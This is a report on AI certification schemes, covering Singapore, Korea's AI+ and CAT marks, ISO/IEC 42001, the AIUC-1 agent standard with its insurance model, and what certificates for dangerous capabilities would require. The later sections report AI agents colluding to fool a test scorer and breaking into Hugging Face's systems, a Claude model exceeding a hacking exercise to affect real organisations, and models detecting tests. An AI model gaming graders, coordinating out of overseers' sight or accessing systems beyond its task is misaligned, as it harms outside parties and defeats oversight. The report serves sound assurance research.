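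Agents make the timing problem in Common Criteria worse. A certified firewall behaves the same way until somebody changes it, but an agent's behaviour also depends on websites and other software outside its owner's control. An agent that passed a test in October might therefore behave differently in November, even if nobody has updated it. The kit's last step is to keep monitoring and retesting. If a company stops, its results show only how the agent behaved when it was last tested.

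### South Korea's AI+ mark

The Korean Standards Association (KSA) took a more conventional approach with its AI+ mark. In July 2020, it gave the first certificates to the technology company LG CNS, the air-conditioning company Otek Carrier, the home-automation company Commax and The White Communication. The KSA called AI+ the world's first AI certification of its kind, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pyojun Association Holds World's First AI Certification Award Ceremony*.

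Applicants for AI+ undergo two assessments. WiseStone, an accredited software laboratory, tests the product against international standards for software quality and examines its AI functions from the user's point of view. The KSA then visits the company to check that it has a system for improving the product's quality. Each assessment makes up for a weakness in the other, since a laboratory tests only one version of a product and an auditor may see good procedures without seeing how well the product works.

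The first awards are weak evidence of how strict AI+ was. The four companies had taken part in the pilot project in which the KSA developed its assessment method, and the full service opened only the following month. All four passed, which would be expected of firms chosen to test a new scheme's procedures.

### Samsung's two marks

In March 2026 the KSA and Nemko, an international testing and certification company, jointly certified a Samsung service that diagnoses faults in home appliances. The service received both AI+ and Nemko's AI Trust Mark. Nemko Digital's *Samsung Earns Korea's First AI Trust Mark Certification* (2026) calls this the two organisations' first official joint certification in Korea.

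A joint assessment can save a company time, much as mutual recognition does for device labels. It can also mislead people about how much checking took place, because two marks are not twice as much evidence as one if both certifiers relied on the same test results.

Nemko states that the service meets international standards for performance, reliability, transparency and AI governance. Its announcement does not list error rates, the tests Nemko ran or any faults that Samsung had to correct. Customers cannot learn from either logo how often the service misses a dangerous fault or recommends an unnecessary repair.

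The announcement also promotes the mark as a way for Korean companies to prepare for the European Union's AI law. Nemko Digital says its business combines strategic advice and assessments. A certifier that sells both has to keep them separate, though this does not mean Nemko Digital advised Samsung on this service.

### What CAT certifies

The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a South Korean standards and testing organisation, runs a second scheme, Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT). This private, voluntary certification covers both AI systems and the way organisations govern them.

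The telecoms company KT announced in July 2026 that its language model Mideum K 2.5 Pro had gained CAT 2.0, the newer version of the certificate. KT sells the model only to businesses, for customer service, office automation and internal work. It does not publish the model for outsiders to examine, so an independent assessment could be particularly useful to its customers.

An earlier model in the series, Mideum K 2.0 Base, already had a CAT certificate. Yun (2026), in *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’*, reports KT's claim that this was the first time models from the same series had passed consecutively. The achievement is modest, but certifying each version separately is sensible because a new model can behave very differently from the last one.

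Yun's report covers the model's abilities more than its trustworthiness, and it gives no results from the CAT assessment. The model completed about 87% of the tasks in a test of how well AI systems use other software, and it scored higher than some similar models on a general benchmark. These results would interest a buyer, but a capable model can still leak personal data or treat customers unfairly.

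The other award went to the government of Gyeonggi Province, for its AI governance system. TTA used ISO/IEC 38507:2022, an international standard on how organisations should oversee their use of AI. The assessment covered five areas: decision-making, use of data, organisational culture and values, compliance with regulations, and risk management.

The province's CAT certificate was the first in the governance category. According to DigitalToday, a South Korean technology news site, the governor has final responsibility, a committee reviews plans and gives advice, an AI bureau coordinates, and individual departments carry out the plans.

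A certificate for these arrangements is evidence that someone is in charge and that the province has a procedure for dealing with risks, but not that any particular AI system in Gyeonggi gives residents accurate answers. KT's certificate covers a model, and is not evidence that a bank or hospital uses that model responsibly. Because both certificates carry the same three-letter mark, a buyer has to check the category to know what was certified.

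Neither news report gives CAT's price, how long a certificate lasts, how many applicants TTA has turned down or how many it has certified. Buyers should ask TTA for the number of refusals in particular, because a list of successful applicants doesn't show how strict a scheme is. They should also ask which documents and test results the assessors reviewed.

TTA's chairman, Son Seung-hyun, promised to support public bodies and companies that want to build AI management systems to international standards. This support could improve how they use AI, but TTA would have to keep it separate from certification, or its assessors could be judging their colleagues' advice.

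### Certification under the AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026, gives certificates a legal role without making them compulsory. Article 30 lets the government support voluntary schemes by funding research, equipment and training, and by helping smaller companies with certification.

The article goes further for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Companies that develop or supply these systems must try to get them verified or certified beforehand. They don't have to succeed, and a company can lawfully sell an uncertified system if it meets the Act's other requirements.

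Public purchasing provides the clearest reward. A public body that wants to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products and services that have been through verification or certification. A state-run hospital might therefore favour a certified diagnostic system over a similar uncertified one. It can still buy the uncertified system if that suits its needs better, so the certificate remains voluntary.

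The preference does not help every certificate holder. KT's model could qualify if a public body used it to decide who receives a benefit, but probably not if it were used to draft routine emails. Gyeonggi's certificate covers its own administration, and the province buys more AI than it sells. Samsung's appliance service is for households and seems unlikely to count as high-impact.

The Act does not name CAT or AI+ as the certificate that public buyers should prefer. If buyers treat all certificates as equal, companies have a reason to choose the cheapest and easiest. Suppose a strict certificate costs a company 50 million won in fees and improvements, a lax one costs 10 million, and both earn the same preference. The company gains from spending the extra 40 million only if its other customers notice the difference. To keep companies from favouring lax certificates, the government would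 need to set a minimum standard for the certificates that count, or public buyers would need to compare them.

### Comparing the two countries

Singapore's 30 tested applications came from 12 countries and territories, so eligibility extends far beyond Singapore, and 30 must be a tiny share of the eligible generative AI applications. South Korea's uptake figures are incomplete. The Korean awards described above are individual examples and cannot be used to estimate the share of AI products that hold a certificate.

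The rigour of both countries' schemes is hard for outsiders to judge. Singapore publishes detailed checklists and testing guides, so anyone can see what a thorough assessment should involve, but companies usually keep the results private. South Korea's certifiers announce which products passed but leave out most of the evidence, so readers can't tell what a product had to do to pass.

Singapore could get much better evidence at little cost. The foundation, which renews each tester's accreditation every year, could ask a second accredited firm to repeat a random sample of the first firm's tests without seeing the results. Large differences would reveal careless or lenient testers, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat. With only five firms, the foundation could start with a few applications whose owners agreed to take part. The KSA and TTA could do the same by sending some certified products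 to another laboratory.

South Korea offers the stronger market reward, because its law directs public buyers to take certificates into account. Singapore's sandbox offers introductions, possible subsidies and practical advice, which help a company improve its product but do not guarantee a sale. A good test report may still win over a large private customer with the expertise to read it.

The Korean preference is less than a year old, and a rule about what buyers must consider is not evidence of what they bought. Researchers could compare similar certified and uncertified products in the same public tenders. If the certified ones won more often at the same price and quality, the certificate would have helped its holders win contracts. To find out whether the public gained too, researchers would also have to check which products worked better after the government had bought them.

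## Management standards, product marks and insured certificates for AI, 2019 to 2026

South Korea's law gives public buyers a reason to prefer certified AI. In most other countries, certifiers have had to win over private customers. The best-known certificate they sell covers how a company manages its AI, while several smaller schemes examine individual products. Since 2025, a start-up has offered a certificate that lets its holder insure against mistakes made by AI agents.

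### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, which UKAS describes as the world's first management-system standard for AI. It follows the same pattern as the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 but has its own list of 38 controls. It requires an organisation to write an AI policy, put named people in charge and assess how its AI systems could affect people.

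The auditor reads the resulting documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. If a company sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions, the auditor might check that the company considered the risk of wrong medical advice, set a limit on errors, tested the chatbot before release and had a manager approve the results. The auditor does not need to test the chatbot. If the company decided to accept one wrong answer in ten, an experienced auditor might object, but the standard sets no stricter limit.

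In a July 2026 webinar on the EU's AI Act, the British Standards Institution (BSI, unrelated to the German security agency with the same initials) noted that ISO/IEC 42001 sets only process-level requirements and lets a company select its controls (BSI, 2026). Article 17 of the act requires providers of high-risk AI to cover the design, verification and validation of each system. A separate European standard, EN 18286, is in preparation to match the law. BSI sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so it had no commercial reason to understate what they cover.

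One advantage of certifying management is that the certificate stays valid when the holder releases a new model, unlike a Common Criteria certificate. For the same reason, it does not show customers whether the latest model is less reliable than the previous one. It is better evidence that somebody will record a complaint about the model and has the authority to act on it.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, set the first rules specifically for bodies that certify AI management systems. Before that, accreditors relied on the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. BSI presents the new standard as a way to ensure that auditors are sufficiently rigorous and meet a common standard of competence. There appear to be no published figures on how many applicants fail or lose their certificates.

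### Developers with certificates

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft also hold certificates for some of their AI services. Amazon's first, from November 2024, covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. That certificate was evidence of how Amazon ran Bedrock but not of how other developers had trained the models available through it.

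The certificate does little to help a customer choose between these suppliers, because they all have one. It could be more useful for comparing smaller companies, which are less likely to have been audited.

No reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates appears to exist. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, accepts them in its public STAR registry of cloud and AI suppliers, but listing is voluntary. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because a small consultancy and a leading AI developer would each add one. So many organisations are eligible that the share certified must be tiny, as with ISO/IEC 27001.

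### Marks for individual products

Several certifiers examine AI products more directly. IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs CertifAIEd, which assesses AI systems for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The Swiss Digital Initiative developed the Digital Trust Label for digital services, whether or not they use AI. The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

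TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, developed its Trusted AI scheme with a software research centre and Johannes Kepler University Linz, its partners in the joint venture Trustifai. According to Trustifai's press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026), the tests cover a system's performance, robustness and reliability in a defined use, along with secure software development and data protection. A system could therefore pass the tests for sorting invoices but be unsuitable for sorting job applications.

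Trustifai also helps companies prepare for TÜV Austria's certification by finding gaps, but this means TÜV Austria judges the clients of a business it partly owns. The press release mentions "numerous projects" but doesn't give the number of projects or failures.

In October 2026, BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometric systems, large language model (LLM) performance and managing product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The biometric assessment supports CE marking under the AI Act, according to BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, so it serves a legal requirement. The LLM service is voluntary. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes independent tests that use realistic situations and defined criteria to assess a model a company has adapted for its own use.

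Such a test comes closer to what a customer wants to know than a management audit does. But BSI's description includes no common pass mark, so two companies' results may be as hard to compare as those from Singapore's pilot.

None of the four organisations appears to publish a reliable total of current holders of its marks, so uptake is unknown. BSI's newest schemes have also had less than two months to attract customers. Designers of such schemes still have no finished common guide. ISO/IEC 42007, which is meant to provide one, was a draft open for public comment until 3 November 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026).

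### A comparison of ten instruments

In July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten ways of governing AI, including laws, guidance, technical tests and marks. One criterion was how clearly each signals trustworthiness to buyers and others in the market.

| Signal to the market | Instruments |
|---|---|
| None | UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation and assessment tools; OECD AI Principles and guidance; NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; ISO/IEC 42001; the HELM Safety benchmark; companies' own responsible-AI tools |
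| Partial | The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems; Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment; IEEE CertifAIEd |
| Strong | Digital Trust Label |

Nine of the ten therefore gave buyers a partial signal or none. ISO/IEC 42001 scored "strong" for assurance and for covering a system's whole life, but "none" for its signal and for addressing a system's impact. None of the ten required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves.

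The scores come from desk research, and the researchers did not ask buyers which marks they recognised or used. Several low scores are unsurprising because UNESCO and the OECD did not write their principles to help anyone choose a product. The "none" for ISO/IEC 42001 seems too harsh, since developers advertise their certificates to business customers. The Digital Trust Label's high score rests on "documented procurement value", but the paper gives no figures for contracts or sales.

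The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, advocates certification, and a gap in the existing instruments supports its case for a new scheme. But the paper says it endorses no particular scheme, and it acknowledges that buyers may care more about price, speed or brand, and that a mark will have little commercial effect unless purchasing rules, investors or insurers take it into account.

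### Whether AI labels change trust

Even a well-known mark may not affect what people think of a product. Experiments with AI labels have produced conflicting results, as did earlier research on web seals.

Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 about situations in which an AI system made decisions. A certification label increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the decision was important. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy but did less to relieve doubts about how well a model performed.

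Wischnewski and colleagues found in a 2024 study that AI certification labels had no effect. They suggested that labels raise trust only in people who do not already trust a system enough. The two results could both be right if the two groups of participants started with different levels of trust.

A later experiment tested behaviour as well as attitudes. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people recruited online to imagine investing inherited money. One group had a robo-adviser, a program that invests on a customer's behalf, with no information about its quality. A second group read that a reliable agency had certified the program as unbiased. A third read that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their preferences, and a fourth had a certified human adviser.

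These differences had almost no effect on participants' trust or on how much they invested. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed changed their trust much more. Participants did tend to invest more with the mathematically verified program, but the amounts in the abstract are inconsistent, since participants had €10,000 to invest and the median investment is listed as €65,000.

The result is interesting because people often say they value such credentials. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said that certification or a professional designation was very important in choosing a financial adviser.

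In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom had experience building AI systems. They showed participants labels, modelled on the EU's energy labels, that summarised a model's performance and resource use. One participant compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine and called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Participants' trust depended heavily on who vouched for the label, but they disagreed about whether that should be the developer or an outside certifier.

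The interviewees were probably more favourable than most, because they had volunteered and five may have been biased by having worked with the researchers. None of this research shows how a company's purchasing department would respond to a certificate. Like the research on web seals, it does not test whether people trust a rigorous label more than a lax one.

### AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents

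The AIUC-1 standard is aimed at business buyers and is meant to give them a financial reason to care about certification. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been Anthropic's first product hire, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani had worked at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kvist compared the standard to SOC 2. AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*.

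The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The controls cover problems that a general security audit can miss, such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. For example, an attacker might email a customer-service agent instructions to send out other customers' details.

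CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of the standard's requirements. A company must flag high-risk outputs for human review and let users give feedback and intervene in real time. At least every three months, it must have an outside party test whether the agent produces harmful or deceptive answers or strays outside its intended role.

A company seeking AIUC-1 certification first chooses the product and the tools and data to include. It then submits evidence of its policies and technical controls, and testers attack the agent. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* describes a process in which the company fixes weaknesses before receiving the final report and certificate. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*.

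AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an audit firm collects the other evidence and writes the report. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February 2026. BSI now also audits operational controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says that auditors must examine the code, settings and logs of the product in use, which is more than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would normally do.

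An AIUC-1 certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests and revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 version changed dozens of requirements and added many for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. Frequent testing suits products that change often, but Mindgard found no published rule on what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test, so customers cannot know how long a failing agent may keep its certificate.

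The certified company also has a lot of control over what the certificate covers. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent". The company decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. A bank could therefore buy an agent whose certificate covers only a simpler version without access to customer accounts. Zeltser adds that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements.

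### Certified companies

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, was the first company to earn the certificate. The coding assistant Cursor also has one. An anonymous wiki, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, adds the automation company UiPath and Intercom, which makes the customer-service agent Fin. There appears to be no reliable count of certificate holders, and nobody knows how many AI agents are eligible, but a handful of named companies must account for a very small share of them.

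Other large numbers are counts of the standard's supporters, not of certified products. Schellman referred to a group of more than 60 security leaders behind AIUC-1, and Sensiba later put the group at more than 250. Mindgard names Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among early participants, but elsewhere describes them as contributors to the standard. Contributing can still be useful if these companies later require the certificate from their suppliers. It can also create a conflict of interest, as when ElevenLabs and UiPath helped develop the standard they then had to meet.

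Since June 2026, companies in the STAR registry have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). This makes the certificate easier to find, but the Alliance contributed to the standard, so it is not a neutral judge of the standard's quality. Konrad (2025) reported in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* that startup founders had mixed reactions when AIUC launched.

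### What thousands of simulated attacks can show

ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The tests imitated documented failures of AI systems, including invented answers and prompt injection. UiPath cites more than 2,000 scenarios in its announcement, as quoted in the wiki. Companies can therefore receive the same certificate after very different amounts of testing, perhaps because their agents do different jobs.

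The number of tests limits how rare a failure they can detect. Suppose an agent passes all n tests, and the tests are a random sample of the attacks it will face. If p is its true failure rate, the chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is approximately 3/n

For 5,835 tests, p is about 0.05%, or one failure in 1,900 attempts. The 14 categories would average about 417 tests each, which puts the limit for a single category at about 0.7%. An attacker can exploit even a rate below that by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%.

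The real tests probably provide less certainty than this calculation implies. ElevenLabs does not say how many tests its agents failed at first. Mindgard explains that the scenarios include many variations on the same kinds of attack, so a pass on one makes a pass on the next more likely. Criminals will also invent attacks that are not in AIUC's collection.

Fixing weaknesses during certification makes the product safer, but it can also inflate the final score. If AIUC retests an agent with the same prompts, the agent may pass because the developer blocked those prompts without solving the underlying problem. Retesting with new attacks of the same type would be more convincing.

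Despite these limits, the testing improves on a checklist. A company with good paperwork but an easily manipulated agent could pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but should have trouble with AIUC's tests. Publishing the failure rate in each category, before and after repairs, would let customers judge how hard the tests are to pass.

### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The security researcher Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC could issue fewer certificates under a stricter standard, and with each refusal it could also lose an insurance customer. The company seeking certification chooses its auditor, which gives the auditor the usual incentive to be lenient.

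Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to products whose issuers paid them. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them the opposite incentive. If they certify a dangerous agent and then insure it, they lose money when it causes harm.

The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, media reports indicate that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It sets prices and sells policies on behalf of partner insurers, reportedly including Beazley. The partner pays the claims and AIUC earns commission, which may include a bonus when claims are low.

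A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a careless company would pay a premium of $50,000 a year and cause average claims of $80,000. AIUC receives 15% of the premium, or $7,500, and a bonus of 10% of the insurer's profit across all its policies. Before the bonus, insuring the careless company changes that profit by:

$50,000 − $7,500 − $80,000 = −$37,500

AIUC's bonus falls by a tenth of this amount, or $3,750. AIUC still gains $3,750, plus whatever it earns from the certification, while the insurer is $33,750 worse off. With these figures, AIUC would lose money on the policy only if its bonus were more than 20% of profit. AIUC's actual terms are not public.

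The founders' reply is still partly convincing. An insurer that keeps losing money can impose stricter rules or end the partnership, and ending it would leave AIUC without a product to sell. TRUSTe had no such partner watching its members' behaviour. But insurance is a separate purchase, so some certified agents may be uninsured, and if those agents failed, the only harm to AIUC would be to its reputation.

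LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers assess risks with their own capital at stake. That argument applies fully to Beazley but only partly to AIUC. A partner insurer could strengthen the scheme by paying another firm to repeat some of AIUC's tests.

Kvist has compared independent testing of agents with car crash tests, which he said Toyota does not carry out itself. But AIUC lacks the structure of the best-known American crash-test body outside government, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Car insurers, who pay for accidents, fund the institute, and it does not sell policies on the cars it rates.

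### What the policies cover and exclude

The ElevenLabs insurance covers risks such as invented answers, unauthorised actions and leaked data, according to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*. Goldman says AIUC's type of policy could cover losses when, for example, a sales agent exposes customers' personal information or a financial assistant misquotes tax rules.

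AIUC and ElevenLabs do not appear to have published the policy's full wording, so its exclusions, payment limits and price are unknown. A customer would need to ask who receives the payment and whether the cover still applies after the developer changes the underlying model or connects the agent to a new tool. Insurance that protects ElevenLabs from a lawsuit may not compensate a business that loses sales because a voice agent gave callers the wrong price.

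Payment limits matter because many agents run on the same few models, so a serious flaw in one model could lead dozens of insured companies to make claims in the same week. Car accidents mostly happen independently, which lets insurers predict the yearly total fairly well, but claims from a single model flaw could cost more than years of premiums. An insurer can protect itself by capping payments or excluding such events, but that would leave customers without cover when they most need it.

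Demand for separate AI policies may grow because ordinary ones increasingly exclude AI. In *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, Rosanes (2026) reported in November that the insurer Cowbell had started selling cover for AI agents to small and medium-sized businesses. The policy addresses situations outside standard cyber and general liability policies, as "ISO exclusions" spread. ISO here means the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, not the international standards body.

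Kvist expects agents that pass AIUC's audit to get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do. AIUC has not published premium or claims data to confirm this, and it probably has too few insured agents to show whether good test results predict fewer losses. It would be better evidence of the certificate's value if an independent insurer charged less to insure certified agents, because that insurer would have no certification business to promote.

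## What a certificate about dangerous AI capabilities would have to show

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 mostly concern the ordinary risks of using AI in a business, such as a wrong answer or a leaked customer record. The most advanced models could also help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could do serious damage while working on their own. Dangerous-capability assurance is evidence that a model cannot cause such harm, or that it will not do so with its safeguards in place.

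Showing that a model cannot help a terrorist make a virus takes different evidence from showing that it will not. Safeguards hardly matter while a model is too weak to help, but they matter a great deal once a newer model is capable enough. A certificate that relied on the older model's limits is then out of date.

### Five claims and the marks that test them

To establish what a model can do, skilled testers have to try hard to draw out its abilities with its safeguards off. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked once, but not whether the model could have helped. For this reason, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs its cybersecurity tests without certain safeguards. Even then, failing to find a dangerous capability is weaker evidence than finding one, because better instructions or tools might bring it out later. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a reassuring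 result may not carry over to real use.

The assessor tests separately whether the safeguards hold, by attacking the product as customers receive it, with its filters and account checks in place. A useful report would describe how much time and skill the testers needed to get round them, or spent trying, since "passed" could mean only that they stopped after a few hours.

The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, so a certificate for those safeguards would not apply to that copy.

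The hardest thing to certify is how a model behaves when nobody is supervising it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An assessor needs many long runs, because bad behaviour may appear in only some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI ran a hacking exercise 43 times with the model Claude Mythos 5, and that in nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If each run independently had the same 21% chance of going wrong, a tester who stopped after three runs would have had about a 50% chance of seeing no such behaviour.

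All of the certificate's claims have to stay true after updates, which already cause problems for certified software. A developer may change the model, its safeguards or the tools it can use, and each change can affect a different claim.

| Claim | What an assessor would do | Closest existing mark |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do when pushed | Have experts test it without safeguards | Apparently none |
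| Safeguards hold | Attack the product as customers use it | AIUC-1, for business agents |
| Weights are secure | Check who has access and try to steal a copy | SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001, if the scope includes the computers that store the weights |
| Behaviour without supervision is acceptable | Study many long runs and records of real use | AIUC-1, in part |
| The claims survive updates | Repeat the tests on new versions | AIUC-1, every quarter |

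No current mark covers the whole list. AIUC-1 comes closest, but each audit examines one company's agent for one purpose, and a different company may have developed the underlying model. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check that a developer has procedures for some items on the list without testing any of those items.

A certificate also needs a threshold, which developers' descriptions of their own risks do not yet supply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) into eight main claims, including that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Supporting claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". These are honest descriptions of uncertain evidence, but a certifier has to answer yes or no. It would need to set a maximum acceptable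 likelihood and find a way to measure whether a model falls below it.

### Buyers have little reason to pay

Most marks benefit sellers because buyers want the quality that the mark certifies. The victims of dangerous AI capabilities are mainly people other than the buyer, so buyers have less reason to value a certificate. The market for connected cameras had the same problem when the Mirai malware used them to attack other people's websites, but the possible harm from AI is far greater.

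A single customer gains little from choosing a safer model. Suppose, for example, that a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A safer model that halved the risk would save society an average of $5 million a year, but a customer who would bear a hundred-thousandth of the damage would gain only $50 a year. If the safer model is slower or refuses legitimate requests more often, that customer will probably choose the riskier one.

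Papakonstantinou and colleagues hope that certification will turn responsible AI from a cost into a competitive advantage. That could happen where a bad product harms its buyer, as it would a hospital. It is much less likely for safeguards against using AI to make bioweapons, because no hospital needs them for its own protection.

Developers have other reasons to be careful, including lawsuits, regulators and conscience. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the company's biological safeguards among measures that were very costly commercially but had strong safety benefits, in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If he is right about the cost, some developers will pay for safety without a market reward, but a competitor can save money by omitting such safeguards, and a voluntary certificate would not change that.

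### Developers outside the scheme

A disaster caused by one AI company's model can hurt everybody, including the customers of its more careful rivals, whereas an uncertified website doesn't harm visitors to a certified one.

How much a single outsider matters depends on the type of danger. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a disaster by accident. The chance of at least one disaster is:

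1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%

If four of them join a scheme that cuts their risk to 0.2%, the total falls to:

1 − 0.998^4 × 0.98 = 2.8%

The scheme is well worth having in this case, although the fifth developer now accounts for most of the remaining risk. With deliberate misuse, however, the attacker can choose a model. If the fifth developer's model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, the attacker will use that one, and the other four developers' certificates will prevent almost nothing. One stolen copy of a certified model's weights could have the same effect.

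The usual measure of uptake can mislead when the risk is misuse, because a scheme that covers 80% of developers may provide far less than 80% of the protection that full coverage would.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Product marks are based on the assumption that danger begins when somebody buys or uses the product. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so there was no product to label.

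Two researchers from METR, the non-profit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that received them began looking for ways to cheat.

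About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a service that supplied them with software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Many worked together on ways to fool the program that scored the test, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their motive seems to have been more to learn how the scoring program worked than to steal the answers.

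According to OpenAI, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. It points out that the tests did not reflect its products, which have cybersecurity safeguards that the test versions lacked. That is a fair defence of the products, but it also means that every label on them could have been accurate while a prototype in OpenAI's laboratory was breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

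A certificate would therefore have to cover how a developer trains and tests its models, including those it never sells. This conflicts with the need to test models without safeguards, because a more realistic test of dangerous abilities can do more damage if the model gets out of the test environment.

Outside assessors face the same hazard. AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in the exercise that went wrong, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all in tests built by one evaluation partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anyone who accredits testers of dangerous capabilities would have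 to check that the testers can contain a model as well as measure its capabilities.

### Too few disasters to check the certifier

An insurer can test a certificate for burglar alarms by comparing burglary claims from properties with and without certified alarms. Nobody can do this for catastrophic AI incidents, because most people would expect even a fairly dangerous system to go a year without a catastrophe.

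The statistical limit on what AIUC-1's simulated attacks could show also applies here, with system-years (one AI system in use for one year) in place of tests. If severe incidents occur independently and none happens in n system-years, the 95% upper bound on the annual rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). A certifier could approve 50 systems, see no severe incidents for a year and still be unable to rule out an annual risk of 3/50, or 6%, for each system, which would be intolerable for most kinds of catastrophe.

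Waiting for better data would take too long. With 20 systems, a certifier would need 15 years to collect the 300 clean system-years required to lower the upper bound to 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 150 years, and by then the systems would be very different from the first ones.

Comparing certified and uncertified systems doesn't solve the problem. Suppose certification halves the annual risk of an incident, from 1% to 0.5%, and researchers follow each group for 50 system-years. They should expect half an incident in the uncertified group and a quarter of an incident in the certified group. There is a 47% chance that neither group has any, in which case a good certifier and a useless one would have identical records.

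Even these figures are too optimistic, because products that share a model also share its flaws. In the worst case, 50 system-years from ten such products provide only as much evidence as five independent ones. The upper bound is then 0.6 incidents a year, which is too high to rule out much.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every incident. Anthropic's search for unauthorised access shows why that is doubtful. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of what its models did and found three cases. The scan missed some other tests with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. None of the four cases was a catastrophe, but the fourth went unnoticed for about seven months even though Anthropic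 had the records.

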